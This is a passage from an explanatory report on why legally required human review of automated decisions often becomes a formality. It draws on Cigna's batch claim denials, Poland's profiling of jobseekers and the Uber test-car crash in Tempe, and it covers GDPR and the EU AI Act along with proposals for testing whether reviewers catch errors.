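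The first two stages provide evidence about whether less review is safe, but 100 patients are too few to rule out uncommon errors. If a physician finds no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 prescriptions with no mistakes found, the limit falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%.

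The weekly sample has to reveal any later deterioration, for instance after a software update. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the AI's error rate jumps to 5%, even a physician who never misses an error would have a 36% chance of seeing none in the first week. A blinded check of each case would make the sample more informative.

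## Documented failures of human review and the laws that require it

An organisation that reduces human checks in planned stages at least knows how much checking remains. In other organisations, a person still signs every decision but examines almost nothing, and outsiders find out only through a leak, a court order or an accident.

### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system was called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, and former employees described how it worked:

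1. Cigna made a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses.
2. Software compared claims with the list and flagged those that didn't match.
3. A company doctor signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about ten seconds.
4. The patient received a letter with the doctor's signature and could appeal.

Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. So the human review that the law required involved very little work.

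The doctors' lack of information was a more basic problem than their lack of time. A doctor who knows only that a procedure and a diagnosis don't match has no grounds for disagreeing with the software, and extra time helps only if the doctor uses it to open the file. Because PxDx was a flags-only system, the doctors could contribute only by clearing its false alarms.

One false alarm involved a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer who read the medical record found it justified.

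Cigna had a financial reason not to have doctors open the files. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, probably less than a proper review of each claim would have cost. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared these cases. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors would rarely learn of a mistake.

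Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and affected only payment, because patients had already received the care. ProPublica did not establish how many claims the system approved or what share of the denials were wrong.

ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US government's insurance programme for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded. That rate doesn't apply to the 300,000 denials, because those were different decisions and people probably appeal when they have a strong case.

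Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains that the court dismissed the claims for wrongful denial because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. But some patients could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, because their plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. According to NFP, Cigna argued that it had discretion to read those terms as allowing its PxDx algorithm, and the court disagreed.

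At that stage a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the doctors failed to review the claims. Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". When the two sides filed their *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) in May, the court had not yet decided what the doctors did.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Staff in Polish job centres interviewed each person, so they had more information than Cigna's doctors, but they rarely changed the computer's result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) describes the profiling system that Poland introduced in 2014. The software scored unemployed people on 24 questions and assigned each person to one of three profiles. It answered eight of the questions, such as those on age and education, from existing records,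 and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during the interview. About a third of unemployed people were in the third profile, which excluded them from most job programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

Counsellors could overrule the software, and about half had done so at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of profiles. Other figures put the share at under 4%. A counsellor who changed a profile had to justify the decision in writing, and an on-screen warning stated that the system recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these changes. Accepting a doubtful profile required no explanation, so a busy or cautious counsellor had good reason to accept it.

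The work and risk of disagreeing seem to explain the low number of changes better than lack of time does, because a counsellor who had already noticed a mistake still had to write a justification and risk an inspection. Counsellors were also busy. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each of them, and in December interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer.

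The 0.58% figure doesn't show how many wrong profiles counsellors let through. If 5% of profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most about 12% of them by overruling the software. Counsellors also influenced the result before the software calculated it. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, so one counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-seeking skills. Another approach was to ensure that a homeless person got the third profile whatever the score. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that many staff treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected.

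Counsellors therefore influenced results beyond the changes they made openly, but much of this influence left no record. An inspector could read the reasons for an open change, but couldn't easily tell whether a counsellor had chosen an answer to correct the software or out of prejudice. Discouraging open disagreement may have encouraged staff to disagree in ways that nobody could check.

Counsellors also could not correct the ministry's scoring formula. Before the launch, the ministry adjusted it to place about 60% of people in the middle profile, partly for budgetary reasons, so a person's profile depended on how the ministry wanted to divide the money as well as on the person's needs. The ministry kept the formula secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. The government withdrew the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found that the rules on personal data belonged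 in an act of parliament.

### The test car in Tempe

The person in Uber's self-driving test car had to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, but she didn't have to approve its decisions. On 18 March 2018 the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision.

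| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| 3.9 seconds | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| 1.2 seconds | The car determined that a collision was imminent but held back its brakes for a second, partly to let the operator take over |
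| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause.

Uber, however, had removed other safeguards. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched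 the recordings.

The operator had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB observed that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they become more complacent as the automation improves. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green therefore calls it inexplicable that the investigators named the operator as the probable cause, since the routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. His argument excuses too much, because choosing to watch a show is different from losing concentration. But Uber could have discovered such behaviour by checking its recordings.

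After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and kept Volvo's braking active. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. This resembles the 1951 proposal by Fitts and colleagues that machines should monitor people.

### Who takes the blame

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

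The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Investigators can easily identify the last person who could have acted, but they find it harder to assign responsibility for design and staffing decisions that many people made months earlier. Naito summarises the problem as responsibility without meaningful control.

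The Tempe crash fits this argument only in part. The operator could have braked, and she broke a company rule by using a phone. But she had no control over how the car's brakes worked or whether a colleague sat beside her. The Cigna case fits less well, because the patients sued the company even though individual doctors had signed the letters.

In Poland, the way the system assigned responsibility may have discouraged checking. Counsellors who overruled the software put their own names to the decision, while those who accepted its result could say they had followed the system. Under such an arrangement, staff who want to avoid blame will tend to accept the software's results. An employer who wants real disagreement could require a short reason for changes and for a random sample of acceptances.

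### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. If a contract or a person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The rule seems easy to avoid because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an organisation could have an employee sign each one.

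The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, Poland's profiles would probably have counted as automated decisions, because counsellors changed so few of them.

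The ruling doesn't specify how much a person must do for their involvement to count. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), notes that courts have set few precedents. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as review by someone with the competence and authority to change the result. Competence and authority are not enough, because Cigna's doctors had medical training but did not see the files, and Polish counsellors could change a profile but had good reason not to.

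Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes into more detail. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

For most uses of AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is the article's closest requirement to a blinded check, although both people may still see the machine's answer.

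These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The later date is for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

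The Act may also not cover systems like those in Poland and at Cigna. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people, and both the Polish formula and Cigna's list seem to fit that description. Article 22 does not have this gap because it covers automated processing of any kind.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In applying this test, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. They allow more automated decisions than before, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention, but keep stricter limits for sensitive information such as health data.

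None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. Like the port contract that requires clerks to look at every truck, they regulate the person's role but not how well the person performs it. The AI Act mentions automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice, as the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did.

### Ben Green's objection and the replies

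Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that such rules can do harm. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the rules require, so the rules give false reassurance and agencies adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

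The Polish system shows how this could happen. The counsellors' power to change a profile suggested that somebody would correct unfair results, but it did not change the formula. However, the ministry might have run the system even if the law had not allowed counsellors to overrule it.

Ben Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve that justification before the agency could adopt the system. In Poland, this process could have revealed that the size of the middle profile was fixed in advance.

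*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* accepts that oversight may fail, or even make matters worse, but calls for continuous assessment of how well it works. This complements the proposal to test oversight before adoption, which can stop an agency from introducing a useless check. Staff are probably most alert when a system is new, so later tests are needed to find out whether they still notice errors after the system has worked well for months.

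Testing whether reviewers catch errors also requires a way to establish the right decision. An insurer can ask independent doctors with full patient files to judge a sample of claims, then see whether its own reviewers reach the same decisions. A job centre would find this harder because no one can say for certain which profile a person should have had, especially if the profiles partly reflect how a ministry wants to divide its budget.

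Green's first step may also be too pessimistic, because it attributes failures of oversight mainly to limits on what people can do. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. An employer can alter some of these by reducing caseloads or no longer requiring written reasons for every change staff make. But that costs money, and at Cigna the savings probably depended on doctors not reviewing the claims.

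More staff may not solve the problem if work arrives faster than an organisation can hire people to review it. Naito notes that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to drafting with AI. He proposes limiting how many submissions enter review so that examiners can check them properly. This would protect the quality of review, but he acknowledges that it would make some applicants wait longer and make the process less fair.

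People can also get a proper review by asking for one. The independent reviewer in the vitamin D case read the medical record and had no earlier decision to defend. The case supports keeping a legal right to human intervention even where routine approval achieves little. However, few people may use that right. Cigna expected 95% of patients not to appeal.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports can show that a legally required review may be only a formality, and they can suggest why. They can't show how often this happens, because successful reviews rarely make the news and we don't know what share of failures does. For example, if 1,000 organisations used human review, the public would hear of 10 failures if review failed in 100 of them and journalists exposed 10% of the cases, but also if it failed in 500 and journalists exposed 2%.

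Many failures also remain hidden. A patient who pays a wrongly denied bill of a few hundred dollars may never learn that the reviewing doctor didn't open the file. The number of scandals could therefore make human review look worse or better than it is.

Reviewers in ordinary offices can behave differently. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match an algorithm's scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on past records and lacked knowledge of the family's situation. These workers did not rubber-stamp the scores, but that doesn't prove they were right to disagree, since someone who ignores every score also ignores the correct ones.

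Case reports are also weak evidence about causes, because several problems usually occur together. Polish counsellors had short interviews, heavy caseloads and a duty to justify changes, and there was no comparable group without that duty. An agency with a similar system could test the duty's effect by dropping it in a random half of its offices and comparing how many planted errors staff correct in each half.
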